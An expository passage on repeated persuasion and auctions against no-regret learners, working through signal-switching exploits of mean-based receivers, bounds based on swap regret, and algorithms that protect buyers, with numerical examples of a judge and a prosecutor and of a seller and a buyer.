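Against a learner, the sender uses two signals. In the first half of the game, it sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B. In the second half, it swaps the signals. Suppose the game has 4,000 rounds with $\varepsilon=0.1$, each state comes up 1,000 times in each half, and the receiver always takes the action with the highest total on the signal she hears.

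| Signal and rounds | State | She takes | Totals of L, M, R at the end | Sender earns | She earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1, first half | A, 1,000 times | L | 100, −1,000, 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Signal 1, start of second half | B, 100 times | L | 0, −900, 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Signal 1, rest of second half | B, 900 times | R | −900, 0, 0 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Signal 2, first half | B, 1,000 times | M | −1,000, 1,000, 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
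| Signal 2, second half | A, 1,000 times | M | −900, 0, 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

On signal 1, L's good record lasts only 100 rounds after the switch because L earned so little per round before it. M's bad record lasts until the end. R therefore leads for 900 rounds, all in state B. The sender earns 1,800 points, or 0.45 per round, instead of 0.

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the sooner she drops L and the closer the sender gets to 0.5. But if $\varepsilon$ is too small, L will never be clearly ahead of R in the first half, and the sender loses 2 points each time she plays R in state A. With $\varepsilon=\sqrt\gamma$, Lin and Chen show that the sender earns $\tfrac12-O(\sqrt\gamma)$ per round from any γ-mean-based receiver. For a Hedge learner with a million rounds, $\eta=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.07$, a direct calculation gives about 0.44.

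If M in state A did give the sender −2 points, as in the published table, the sender would lose 2,000 points in the last row and finish at −200. It can avoid this by sending a new signal, signal 3, in state A during the second half. The receiver learns to take L on signal 3, which gives the sender 0, and the sender keeps the 1,800 points from signal 1. So the exploit works with either entry, but it requires a third signal with the published one.

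### What the exploit costs the receiver

On signal 1 the receiver earns 0 in total. Always taking M or always taking R would also have earned 0, and always taking L would have earned −900, so she has no regret. But the state was B every time she took R, so replacing R with M would have earned her 900 more points. Her swap regret is therefore 900, and it approaches 1,000, or $T/4$, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If she has full-information feedback, she learns after each of these 900 rounds that M would have earned her 1 point, but she still takes R the next time.

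Over the whole game, signal 1 comes equally often with A and with B. If the receiver had taken L and R with the same frequencies but at random times, the sender would have earned nothing on average. The sender's whole gain therefore comes from the timing of her actions. The earlier reduction to approximate best response could leave out timing because the scheme was fixed.

Whether the exploit makes the receiver worse off depends on which of the committed sender's optimal schemes it is compared with. Revealing nothing and revealing everything are both optimal in this game, since both give the sender 0, but the receiver gets 0 per round when nothing is revealed and 0.55 when everything is. Under the exploit with two signals she gets 0, the same as when nothing is revealed. With the third signal she earns 1,100 points, or 0.275 per round, because signal 2 never changes its meaning and signal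 3 is honest too. Her lack of regret means she can't end up much worse off than if she had ignored the signals and taken one action throughout, but it doesn't guarantee her any of the value of the information.

### More signals, and a judge who can decline to rule

With more signals, the sender can get more than half a point per round. It splits the game into phases and introduces a new signal in each. During a phase, it sends the new signal in state A and the previous phase's new signal in state B. Each signal thus gains a reputation for indicating state A in one phase and loses it in the next. With ten phases of 400 rounds and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the sender earns 0.81 per round. With many long phases and a small $\varepsilon$, its earnings per round approach 1, the most it could get if it chose the receiver's actions itself. The phases can't be too short, because a mean-based learner needs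 enough rounds with each new signal for one action to be clearly ahead.

The prosecutor can use the same method if the judge has a third action. Suppose she can also decline to rule, which gives her 0.7 whether or not the defendant is guilty and gives the prosecutor 0.5. An informed judge convicts if her belief in guilt is at least 0.7, acquits if it is below 0.3, and declines in between. The prosecutor's best scheme against an informed judge is to reveal nothing. Her belief stays at 0.3, she declines every time, and he earns $U^*=0.5$.

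Now he faces a judge who goes by her totals, and he brings in a new kind of forensic evidence every 1,000 cases. He presents the new kind against the 300 guilty defendants and the previous kind against the 700 innocent ones. She convicts all 300 guilty defendants. Her record for the previous kind starts with 300 guilty defendants and no innocent ones, so she also convicts the first 129 innocent defendants, until the share of guilty ones in that record falls below 0.7. She declines to rule on the other 571. He earns about 714 points per 1,000 cases (apart from the first phase, when there is no previous kind to use). She earns about 700, the same as if she had always declined. The prosecutor gains because the judge has a middle option that he prefers to acquittal, and her record leads her to convict and then decline when she should acquit. His gain doesn't depend on an unusual payoff table.

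### The exploit as a route through the learner's totals

The idea comes from Deng and colleagues, whose game has the same payoffs for the learner. Their optimizer chooses between two actions, Top and Bottom, which replace the random states A and B. It plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second, and earns about 1 per round, although the Stackelberg value is 0. Lin and Chen's sender can't choose the state, but it can choose the signal under which each state appears. In Deng and colleagues' game, the optimizer loses 2 points when the learner takes M, whichever action the optimizer plays. This does no harm because the learner hardly ever takes M, and it may be the source of the −2 in Lin and Chen's table.

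Deng and colleagues also describe the best possible exploit as a control problem. A mean-based learner's behavior depends almost entirely on her totals, so one can treat the totals as a position that the optimizer moves. Only the differences between totals matter, so with three actions the position is given by two numbers, L's lead over R and M's lead over R. Each round of state A changes these leads by $(\varepsilon,-1)$, and each round of state B by $(-1,+1)$. The plane divides into three wedges that meet at the origin, and the learner takes a different action in each.

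In the example with 4,000 rounds, the route on signal 1 is

$$(0,0)\to(100,-1000)\to(0,-900)\to(-900,0).$$

The first two legs lie in L's wedge and earn the sender nothing. The last leg crosses R's wedge in the direction of state B and earns 2 points a round. The optimizer must find the route with the highest average payoff. Deng and colleagues show that it can replace several steps within one wedge with a single step in their average direction, so only the points where the route crosses from one wedge to another matter. Doubling the length of every step doubles the total payoff and leaves the average unchanged.

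They prove that a single schedule, fixed in advance, can get as close as one likes to the value of the best route against every mean-based learner. No fixed schedule can guarantee more than this value against all of them, though an optimizer that knows the learner's exact algorithm may do better. They did not find a way to compute the best route, but they conjecture that it needs at most as many steps as the learner has actions, either starting from the origin or forming a loop that the optimizer can repeat. A sender with several signals has a harder problem than the optimizer, because each signal has its own set of totals and nature decides which direction of movement is available in each round.

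### Computing the best exploit

Later work found that no efficient method can solve the optimizer's problem in general, unless P = NP (which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) showed this for a learner who always takes the action with the highest total, in the sense that no efficient method is sure to get within a certain fixed number of points of the best plan. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) showed that against Hedge the shortfall can be a fixed amount per round, so that it grows with the length of the game. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this result to every deterministic mean-based rule whose $\gamma$ shrinks fast enough, and they let the optimizer randomize in each round. ("Deterministic" here means that the past fixes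 the learner's probabilities, as it does for Hedge with full-information feedback.)

The proof uses the same trick of building a reputation and then using it up. It starts from a network of points, some of them neighbors. For each point, the optimizer has one action that builds up a record for one of the learner's actions and another that earns a reward while that record lasts. If the optimizer builds up records for two neighboring points, another of the learner's actions overtakes both, and the optimizer earns nothing from it. A good plan therefore has to find a large set of points, no two of which are neighbors. Computer scientists already knew that finding such a set is hard, even if a set much smaller than the largest one would do.

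This gives the receiver little protection. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis stress that their result concerns the worst case, with games that they construct for the proof and that grow with the number of rounds. The unavoidable loss they prove is at most 1/48 of a point per round, with the optimizer's payoffs between 0 and 1. Their games also have no signals. A sender doesn't need the best exploit to profit, and in Lin and Chen's example, a single switch halfway through is enough.

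When the optimizer's gain is the learner's loss, planning is easy but can earn the optimizer little extra. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the optimizer can best respond to the learner's current probabilities in each round. Its total is then within the learner's regret bound of the best plan's total, and no plan earns more than the Stackelberg value plus that regret. For Hedge with the usual learning rate, the total surplus is of order $\sqrt T$, so the surplus per round vanishes as $T$ grows.

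Other work studies different learners or goals. *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (2024) identifies a class of games in which an optimizer can use control theory to steer a learner who follows gradient descent. According to Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, it is still an open question how hard it is, in general, to plan against one common form of gradient descent. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) aims only to bring the learner to the Stackelberg outcome, and measures the optimizer by how far its payoff falls short of the Stackelberg value.

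### What the sender has to know

To use Lin and Chen's exploit, the sender must know both parties' payoffs and that the receiver is mean-based with a small $\gamma$. It doesn't need to know which mean-based algorithm she uses or observe her actions, because it can work out her totals from the states and signals. In the hardness results, the optimizer knows much more (the learner's exact rule, both payoff tables and the number of rounds), and planning is still hard.

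A sender who is wrong about the receiver's payoffs can earn much less. Suppose the receiver loses half a point when she chooses M in state A, but the sender thinks she loses a full point. After the first half, M is only 500 points behind R on signal 1, and it catches up halfway through the second half. The sender earns 800 points instead of 1,800. The receiver's earlier experience can also reduce the sender's earnings. If she had heard signal 1 in state B 1,000 times before the game began, M would never fall behind, and the sender would earn nothing.

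The sender may also be wrong about how the receiver learns. If she notices every change at once, Lin and Chen's sender gets 0, so it loses nothing by trying. The prosecutor who changes the kind of evidence he uses would earn 0.3 instead of the 0.5 he could have had by revealing nothing. Within each phase, his evidence separates the guilty from the innocent perfectly, so a judge who notices the change convicts only the guilty.

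### Receivers who forget

A receiver who drops old cases from her record may be harder to exploit, because an old reputation can't mislead her for long, but this depends on how she forgets them.

Suppose the receiver keeps only the last 100 cases for each signal. In Lin and Chen's example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, however long the sender builds up signal 1 in state A, after the switch she takes L for about 10 rounds, R for about 40, and then M. The sender earns 80 points from the switch instead of 1,800. If it rebuilds the reputation by sending the same signal in state A, her totals pass back through the mixtures at which she takes R. She does so for about 40 rounds in state A, which loses the sender the 80 points it gained, so it needs a new signal each time to gain more.

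This kind of forgetting causes mistakes even when the sender is honest. Suppose a judge remembers only the last 100 "g" cases, and 57% of defendants with that signal are guilty. Her record will sometimes be misleading by chance, so she wrongly acquits on about 7% of the "g" signals, however long the game lasts. A judge who remembers everything makes only about 23 such mistakes in total.

A receiver who forgets cases after a fixed time can be easier to exploit than one who never forgets. Suppose she keeps all cases from the last 400 rounds, whatever the signal, and drops everything older. The sender can then use the method with many phases, each 200 rounds long, with only four signals. It uses each signal for two phases, first to build the signal's reputation and then to exploit it, and leaves it unused for the next two. By then she has dropped every case that came with that signal, so the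 sender can use it again. The sender earns about 0.9 per round for as long as the game lasts, whereas against a receiver who remembered everything it would need a new signal for every phase.

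## Which ways of learning stop the sender from earning more?

In Lin and Chen's three-action example, the receiver had no regret, yet the sender earned 0.45 per round instead of 0. Every time the receiver saw signal 1 and took R, the state was B, but she never used this pattern. A receiver with low swap regret can't ignore such a pattern for long.

Lin and Chen prove that low swap regret is enough to hold the sender to $U^*$. If the receiver's total swap regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\text{SReg}(T)$, the sender's average payoff is at most

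$$U^* + 2B\left(1+\frac{2}{p_0}\right)\frac{1}{G}\,\frac{\text{SReg}(T)}{T}.$$

As before, $B$ bounds the size of the sender's payoff, $p_0$ is the probability of the rarest state, and $G$ is the margin by which each action beats the others at some belief. The bound applies once swap regret per round is below $Gp_0/2$. It holds even if the sender knows the receiver's algorithm, works out her response before each round and changes the scheme every time. Deng and colleagues had already proved a cap of this kind for games without signals. Lin and Chen's version shows that the sender can't get around it by knowing the state when the receiver doesn't. (The cap can fail if the receiver has private information of her own.)

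### Treating her action as part of the signal

The proof turns the $T$ rounds into a single round in which the sender is committed. Lin and Chen sort the rounds by the signal and the action together, because the scheme may change from round to round and they can no longer replace the receiver with her average strategy.

1. Let $q_{s,a}$ be the expected share of rounds in which the signal is $s$ and the receiver takes $a$, and let $\mu_{s,a}$ be the distribution of states in those rounds. Now imagine a sender who commits to sending the pair $(s,a)$ as one richer signal, with probability $q_{s,a}$, and so leaves an informed receiver with the belief $\mu_{s,a}$. Nature drew every state from the prior, so these beliefs average to the prior. By Bayes plausibility, some signaling scheme produces them.

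2. Suppose the receiver obeys the richer signal and takes $a$ whenever she hears $(s,a)$. Both parties then earn exactly what they averaged over the $T$ rounds. She might gain by disobeying, but a rule for disobeying assigns an action to each pair $(s,a)$, and swap regret already allows every such rule. The best one would gain her at most $\delta=\text{SReg}(T)/T$, so obedience is a δ-approximate best response.

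3. A small change to the scheme makes obedience exactly optimal. Let $\delta_{s,a}$ be how much worse $a$ is than the best action at $\mu_{s,a}$, and move $\mu_{s,a}$ toward a belief at which $a$ beats every other action by $G$. If the weight on the new belief is $\theta=\delta_{s,a}/(G+\delta_{s,a})$, the advantage of $a$ over any other action is at least

$$(1-\theta)(-\delta_{s,a})+\theta G=0.$$

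The losses $\delta_{s,a}$ average to at most $\delta$, so the weights average to at most $\delta/G$. If the shifted beliefs don't average to the prior, the sender needs an extra signal to correct this, sent with probability at most $2\delta/(p_0G)$.

Under the new scheme, an informed receiver can do no better than obey, so the sender earns at most $U^*$. Shifting the beliefs changed the sender's payoff by at most $2B\delta/G$, and adding the extra signal changed it by at most $4B\delta/(p_0G)$. The original payoff therefore can't exceed $U^*$ by more than the sum of these two amounts, which is the bound above.

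Ordinary regret is too weak for the second step because it compares the receiver's choices with alternatives that depend on $s$ alone. In the exploit, the pair (signal 1, R) occurs only in state B. An informed receiver who heard that pair would take M, and the sender's profit would disappear.

### What a point of swap regret is worth to the sender

The sender's possible gain is proportional to $\delta$, while its possible loss is proportional to $\sqrt\delta$. In the courtroom example, suppose the judge can only convict or acquit. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, so if the prosecutor wins a share $0.6+x$ of his cases, the judge must have convicted at least $x$ more innocent defendants than guilty ones per case. Acquitting everyone would then have earned the judge at least $x$ more, so the prosecutor can't win more than $0.6+\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$, he can win at most 0.61 of his cases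 but is guaranteed only 0.455.

Rare mistakes that barely lower the receiver's payoff can greatly lower the sender's payoff, but they can't raise it much above what the sender could get with commitment. If an action is only slightly wrong at some belief, a committed sender could have induced the same action by changing that belief slightly.

How much the sender can gain from each point of the receiver's swap regret depends on the game. In the game where the judge can also decline to rule, declining gives her 0.7 points and the prosecutor 0.5. He earned 714 points per 1,000 cases instead of 500 by changing the kind of evidence every 1,000 cases. She declined to rule on 571 innocent defendants and would have earned 0.3 more for each by acquitting, so her swap regret was about 171 points. His gain of 214 points is 1.25 times her swap regret, and a direct calculation shows that no strategy gives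 him a higher ratio. Lin and Chen's general formula would allow a gain of 77 points for each point of swap regret, which greatly overstates what he can gain in this game.

### With two actions, ordinary regret is enough

A judge who can only convict or acquit doesn't need a special algorithm, because with two actions her swap regret on a signal is at most twice her regret, or zero if her regret is negative. Suppose 200 defendants came with the signal "g". She convicted 100, of whom 45 were guilty, and acquitted the other 100, of whom 52 were guilty. She would have gained 10 correct verdicts by acquitting the first group and 4 by convicting the second. Her regret is the larger of these gains, 10, and her swap regret is their sum, 14.

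If the receiver has only two actions and runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each signal, her swap regret per round goes to zero along with her regret, so Lin and Chen's cap on the sender's earnings applies. This holds even for Hedge and other mean-based algorithms, which a sender can exploit only when the receiver has at least three actions.

Her regret has to be low on every signal, though, not just in total. Suppose X earns 1 in state A and −1 in state B, and Y earns the reverse. On signal 1, the state is A four times and then B four times, and she switches from X to Y when the state changes. She earns 8, while either fixed action would have earned 0, so her regret is −8. On signal 2, the state is B eight times, and she plays X in half of the rounds. She earns 0, while Y would have earned 8, so her regret is 8. Her total regret is zero, but her swap regret is 8. Running a separate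 copy of the algorithm for each signal prevents this, because each copy guarantees low regret on its own signal.

This bound fails with three actions. There are then 27 replacement rules for a signal, and only three always choose the same action. The rule that works against Lin and Chen's sender replaces R with M and keeps L. Comparing the receiver's record with fixed actions doesn't test this rule.

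### Keeping a separate record for each action

One way to get low swap regret is to treat every replacement rule as an option and run an ordinary no-regret algorithm over all of them. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) describes this older approach, whose drawback is how quickly the number of rules grows, from 27 with three actions to ten billion with ten.

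Blum and Mansour's conversion needs only one no-regret learner for each action, and that learner recommends what to do instead of the action. For a single signal with actions L, M and R, one round might go as follows.

1. Each adviser states probabilities. L's adviser recommends L with probability 0.9 and R with 0.1. R's adviser recommends R with 0.8 and M with 0.2. M's adviser recommends M with 0.9 and L with 0.1.
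2. The receiver looks for probabilities that stay the same when every adviser redistributes the share of its own action. Here they are 0.4 for L, 0.2 for R and 0.4 for M. For R, for instance, $0.4\times0.1+0.2\times0.8=0.2$. Such probabilities always exist.
3. She draws an action and learns what each action would have earned. She passes these payoffs to each adviser, scaled by the probability of its action, so R's adviser gets them at one fifth of their size.

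The second step makes the advisers' payoffs add up to the receiver's payoff, so her swap regret is at most the sum of their regrets.

The exploit on signal 1 shows the effect of keeping separate records. For simplicity, suppose each adviser always recommends the action with the highest total in its own record, and the receiver starts with L. After 1,000 rounds of state A, L's adviser has totals of 100 for L, −1,000 for M and 0 for R. The sender then switches to state B, and about 100 rounds later this adviser starts recommending R.

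An ordinary learner would now play R for 900 rounds, because M is still 900 points behind in her only record. But R's adviser counts only the rounds in which she took R, and so far there are none. After one such round M is ahead, and she changes to M. The sender earns about 2 points instead of 1,800, and she earns about 900 on this signal instead of 0. (Advisers with a real no-regret guarantee have to randomize, so R's adviser would build up a small record in the first half and the change to M would take longer.)

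A receiver with low swap regret can still be slow to notice a change. For example, the state on signal 2 may be B for 1,000 rounds and then A for 1,000 rounds. M's adviser recommends M throughout, so the receiver loses in the second half everything she gained in the first. She has no swap regret because replacing M with another action would not have earned her more over the whole period. The sender could mislead her for 1,000 rounds, but in this game it earns nothing when she takes M.

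### The cost in rounds

Getting the extra protection of low swap regret takes more rounds. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* compares how many rounds a learner with $N$ actions needs to bring her regret per round down to $\varepsilon$. With full-information feedback, and ignoring constant factors, she needs $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for ordinary regret and $N\log N/\varepsilon^2$ for swap regret with Blum and Mansour's method. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 11,000 versus 33,000 rounds with three actions, and about 69,000 versus 69 million with 1,000 actions. If the learner sees only the payoff of the action she took, the best earlier methods for swap regret needed about $N^2\log N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

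The receiver also has to learn each signal separately, and a sender can exploit this by introducing new ones. The prosecutor in the earlier example brings in a new kind of evidence every 1,000 cases. Suppose the judge can decline to rule and uses Blum and Mansour's method, with three copies of Randomized Weighted Majority for each signal. She hears each signal about 1,000 times, and adding up the copies' regret bounds limits her swap regret to about 199 points per signal. At 1.25 points of gain per point of swap regret, that limit would let him earn up to 0.75 per case, more than the 0.714 he got from a mean-based judge.

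She may do much better than the bound, but it doesn't rule out the exploit. If each kind of evidence stayed in use for 100,000 cases, his ceiling would fall to about 0.525. The ceiling therefore protects her only if the number of signals stays small compared with the number of rounds.

TreeSwap, the newer method in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, is for learners with an enormous number of actions, such as players who choose a plan covering every situation in a long game. Given an algorithm whose ordinary regret per round falls to $\varepsilon$ after $M$ rounds, TreeSwap reduces swap regret per round to $\varepsilon+1/d$ after $M^d$ rounds, for any whole number $d$. The number of actions affects this result only through $M$, which grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. But a lower target for swap regret requires a larger exponent $d$.

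When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, TreeSwap can reach a very loose target, swap regret of 0.5 per round, with $d=3$ and $\varepsilon=1/6$. Ignoring constant factors, it then needs fewer rounds than Blum and Mansour's method only if the learner has more than about 2.5 million actions, so it wouldn't help a judge with three possible verdicts.

The same paper also proves a lower bound. To guarantee swap regret of $\varepsilon$, any algorithm needs either roughly $N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds or a number that grows exponentially in a power of $1/\varepsilon$. This holds even if the opponent decides in advance how to generate the payoffs and knows nothing about the algorithm.

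### Is low swap regret necessary?

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that, without signals or private information, no learning rule with high swap regret holds the optimizer to the Stackelberg value, the counterpart of $U^*$, in every game. If a learner's algorithm can have swap regret of $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer earns $R/2$ more in total than it would at the Stackelberg value.

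They build the game from the learner's own mistakes. Let $\pi$ be the replacement rule that would have gained her $R$. The optimizer's actions control what each of her actions earns, so it can reproduce the sequence on which she did badly. When she takes action $a$, the optimizer's payoff is half of what she would have gained by taking $\pi(a)$ instead:

$$u(a)=\tfrac12\big(v(\pi(a))-v(a)\big).$$

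The optimizer earns $R/2$ over the whole sequence. If it instead announced a fixed strategy and the learner best responded, she could not gain by switching actions, so the optimizer would earn at most 0.

Lin and Chen's example has this structure. The rule the receiver overlooks replaces R with M and changes nothing else. The formula then gives the sender 0 for L and M in both states, and −1/2 for R in state A and 1/2 for R in state B. Multiplying these by four gives the sender's payoffs in the exploit, including the 0 for M in state A that the proof requires.

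Mansour and colleagues didn't prove that low swap regret is necessary in persuasion. An optimizer can choose the actions that produce the bad sequence, but a sender can't choose the states, which nature draws from the prior. The sender can choose which signal to send in each state, but it must send one in every state, so it may lose in some states what it gains in others.

The result also concerns the worst game for a given algorithm. A learner with high swap regret may be safe in the game she plays, for instance if the sender's gain is always her loss. She needs low swap regret if she doesn't know what the sender wants.

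### Does the cap make the receiver better off?

Holding the sender to $U^*$ may not benefit the receiver. In the original courtroom example, when the prosecutor earns 0.6, the judge does no better than if she acquitted everyone. Low swap regret protects the judge from exploitation, but it doesn't give the prosecutor a reason to tell her more.

It can even give the sender a reason to tell her less. Suppose Lin and Chen's sender loses 0.1 in either state when the receiver takes M, with all other payoffs unchanged. $U^*$ is still 0, but the sender can now reach it only by revealing nothing, because an informative scheme would sometimes lead the receiver to take M. In the long run, a no-swap-regret receiver therefore earns about 0 from a sender that aims for $U^*$.

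Against a mean-based receiver, the sender can use the exploit with three signals. In the example with 4,000 rounds, it loses 100 points while she takes M on signal 2 and still earns 0.425 per round. She still earns 0.275 per round from signals 2 and 3, so the exploited receiver ends up better off than the protected one. (A sender with more signals would switch more often and leave her less.)

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning algorithms by the learner's payoff. Its model has no signals. The learner knows her own payoffs but not those of her opponent, the optimizer. She commits to an algorithm, and the optimizer then plays whatever is best for it over the whole game. One algorithm *Pareto-dominates* another if it earns her at least as much per round in the long run against every possible optimizer, and more against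 some. An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other algorithm dominates it.

The comparison uses each algorithm's *menu*, the set of long-run outcomes that an optimizer can bring about. An outcome here means how often each pair of actions occurs. If the learner has no weakly dominated actions, all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu. It consists of the outcomes in which the optimizer plays a fixed strategy and the learner best responds, and mixtures of these outcomes. The learner's choice among no-swap-regret algorithms therefore makes no long-run difference to either side, so she can choose by speed. Every other no-regret algorithm lets the optimizer bring about all of these outcomes and possibly more.

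Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal, and that Hedge and related algorithms are dominated in some games. In their example, the learner can stay out, make a small bet or make a large bet. Staying out earns 0. The small bet wins 1/3 or loses 1/6, and the large bet wins or loses 1/2.

The optimizer decides whether bets win. In the first half of the game it lets them win two thirds of the time, and a mean-based learner may make the large bet, which earns her 1/6 per round. In the second half every bet loses. The small bet still has the best record, so she makes it until the end and loses 1/6 per round. Her average over the game is 0, but staying out in the second half would have raised it to 1/12.

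No optimizer can push a no-regret learner's payoff below 0 in this game, so this outcome is as bad as any she could face. She would lose nothing by removing it from the menu, because an optimizer that would have chosen it would have to choose another outcome that gives her at least as much. A Pareto-optimal algorithm therefore leaves out outcomes that give the learner her lowest possible payoff and leave her with swap regret.

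An algorithm can still be Pareto-optimal if its menu includes outcomes that have swap regret but give the learner more than this minimum, and infinitely many Pareto-optimal algorithms are of this kind. To build one, the learner starts with a no-swap-regret algorithm and adds outcomes to its menu that have no ordinary regret and give her more than the minimum. The optimizer picks one of the added outcomes, and both sides follow an agreed schedule of moves that leads to it. If the optimizer departs from the schedule, the learner goes back to the no-swap-regret algorithm.

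In many games where a Pareto-optimal algorithm dominates Hedge, that algorithm also has swap regret. In those games, switching from Hedge to a no-swap-regret algorithm can make the learner worse off against some optimizers. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite earlier work on contracts in which both sides gain when the learner uses an algorithm the other side can manipulate.

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) extends the theory to a wider class of games, with its own version of swap regret. According to the paper, for every algorithm with high regret of this kind, there is some optimizer against which the learner would earn strictly more with a low-regret algorithm.

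However, Pareto-optimality is a weak standard. It is also met by an algorithm that finds the learner's best possible outcome and plays her part in it forever, whatever the optimizer does. This algorithm learns nothing and can have very high regret.

A judge who wants to hold the prosecutor below $U^*$ has to accept this sort of regret, because he can earn nearly $U^*$ against every no-regret learner, by Lin and Chen's guarantee. Suppose there are two signals, and the judge convicts on a signal only as long as every past defendant with that signal was guilty. The prosecutor's best reply is to disclose everything until the last few cases. He earns 0.3 per case, and almost all of her verdicts are correct.

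But if honest forensic tests flag 33 of every 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty and 3 who are innocent, she soon acquits everyone. She then gets 70 verdicts right, whereas she would get 97 right by convicting only the flagged defendants.

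## What changes when the receiver has private information?

Lin and Chen's cap assumes that the receiver knows nothing relevant that the sender doesn't. But a judge may have heard from a witness the prosecutor never met, or may want more proof in some cases than in others. The sender can then earn more than $U^*$ (what it could earn by committing to a scheme without knowing the receiver's private information), even if the receiver has no swap regret and only two actions. Researchers first found this in auctions, where the private information is how much the buyer values the item.

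### A seller who starts by giving the item away

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman and colleagues study a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer. Her value for the item changes at random from round to round, and only she sees it. She learns how to bid from experience, keeping a separate record for each value. The seller can change the price every round, and the buyer finds out the price only after bidding.

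Suppose the buyer's value is 1/4 or 1/2, with equal probability. A committed seller can charge 1/4 and always sell, or charge 1/2 and sell half the time. Either way it earns 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds, and no other scheme earns more. The items are worth 450 to the buyer in total.

Now suppose the buyer is mean-based, so she nearly always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far. She can take the item or leave it, and the seller sets the price at 0 for the first 600 rounds and 1 for the last 600.

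| Her value | Rounds 1–600 (price 0) | Rounds 601–1,200 (price 1) | She pays | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | takes it 300 times, gains 150 | takes it 300 times, loses 150 | 300 | 0 |
| 1/4 | takes it 300 times, gains 75 | takes it 100 times, loses 75, then stops | 100 | 0 |

The seller earns 400 instead of 300, and the buyer ends up with nothing. A steady price of 1/4 would have left her 150.

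The seller can also win back the low-value buyer. When she stops buying around round 800, the seller adds a second offer of the same item, which is free for 200 rounds and costs 1 for the last 200. When her value is 1/4, she takes the new offer 100 times for free, gaining 25, and then pays 1 about 33 times before giving up again. When her value is 1/2, she is still ahead on the old offer, and the new one catches up only when it also starts to cost 1. The seller now earns 433. A third offer, timed in the same way, raises this to 444, and further offers bring it as close to 450 as the seller likes.

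Braverman and colleagues prove that this works against every mean-based buyer. The same sequence of offers works for all distributions of values between 0 and 1, so the seller doesn't need to know how likely each value is. By their formula, 59 offers are enough for the seller to get within 10% of the buyer's whole value in the long run.

### Why swap regret doesn't help

In the table, the buyer has no swap regret at either value. At 1/2 she always takes the item and breaks even, so never taking it would have earned her the same. At 1/4 she breaks even on the rounds in which she takes it, and she is right to stop when she does. Mansour and colleagues use this example to show that it isn't enough to run a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each value. (They put the seller's earnings at 3/8 per round, which assumes that the low-value buyer keeps buying until three quarters of the way through.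 By their own payoff formula she stops after two thirds, so the figure should be 1/3. This is still more than 1/4.)

The buyer pays an average price of 1/2 when her value is 1/2, and 1/4 when her value is 1/4. The seller therefore charges her, on average, what the item is worth to her, without seeing her value. A fixed rule for setting prices can't do this, because it gives her the same prices at both values. Here, she stops sooner when her value is low, so a larger share of her purchases comes from the free period.

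Lin and Chen's proof also fails when the receiver has private information. It replaces the repeated game with a single round in which the sender sends the receiver's action along with the signal. The sender can't do this if the receiver's action depends on something only she knows.

Low swap regret at each value limits what the seller can earn, but in this example the limit is too high to protect the buyer. Mansour and colleagues study *Bayesian games*, in which the learner has a private *type* (here, the buyer's value) that the optimizer doesn't see. They show that if the learner has low swap regret for each type, the optimizer can't earn more in the long run than it would if it could see her type and commit to a separate strategy for each one. A seller who could see the buyer's value would charge her exactly that, so the limit here is 3/8 per round, her whole value.

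### Learning from what she does at other values

The high-value buyer could have done better by copying her own low-value behavior. If she had stopped buying at round 800 at both values, she would have gained 150 from the free rounds and lost 50 afterwards, for a total of 100 instead of 0.

Braverman and colleagues build an algorithm around this idea. The buyer runs one no-regret learner for each value. Each learner chooses among the possible bids and, for every lower value $v'$, the option of acting as if the buyer's value were $v'$. If it chooses $v'$, the buyer gets the bid from the learner for $v'$.

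This is enough to hold the seller to 1/4 in the example. Let $x_L$ and $x_H$ be the fractions of low-value and high-value rounds in which she gets the item, and let $r_L$ and $r_H$ be her average payments in those rounds. Ignoring small amounts of regret, she doesn't regret buying at the low value, so $r_L\le x_L/4$. At the high value, she doesn't regret failing to copy the low-value learner, so

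$$\frac{x_H}{2}-r_H\;\ge\;\frac{x_L}{2}-r_L.$$

Together these give

$$\frac{r_L+r_H}{2}\;\le\;\frac12\left(2r_L-\frac{x_L}{2}+\frac{x_H}{2}\right)\;\le\;\frac{x_H}{4}\;\le\;\frac14.$$

The condition on copying is the same one that makes a buyer willing to report her value truthfully in an ordinary auction, so the seller can't beat the best one-round auction. In general, if there are $m$ values and each learner has total regret of at most $R$, the seller's total earnings exceed this benchmark by at most order $m\sqrt{RT}$. If $R$ is of order $\sqrt T$, the excess per round goes to zero as $T$ grows.

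A simpler precaution is never to bid more than the item is worth to her. The auction can't charge her more than she bids, so the exploit works only if she bids 1 for an item worth at most 1/2. With the two values in the example, this rule also limits the seller to 1/4 per round, but it fails with more values. If her value is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, the seller can earn 7/24 per round instead of 1/4 by lowering its minimum price partway through. The rule also relies on higher bids never lowering her chance of getting the item. Otherwise, the seller can again take nearly everything from a mean-based buyer.

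The problem remains when buyers compete. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) design an auction that extracts the full expected value of the item from several mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. But Braverman and colleagues show that if every buyer can copy her own behavior at any other value, including higher ones, the seller can do no better in the long run than repeat the best one-round auction.

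### Polytope swap regret

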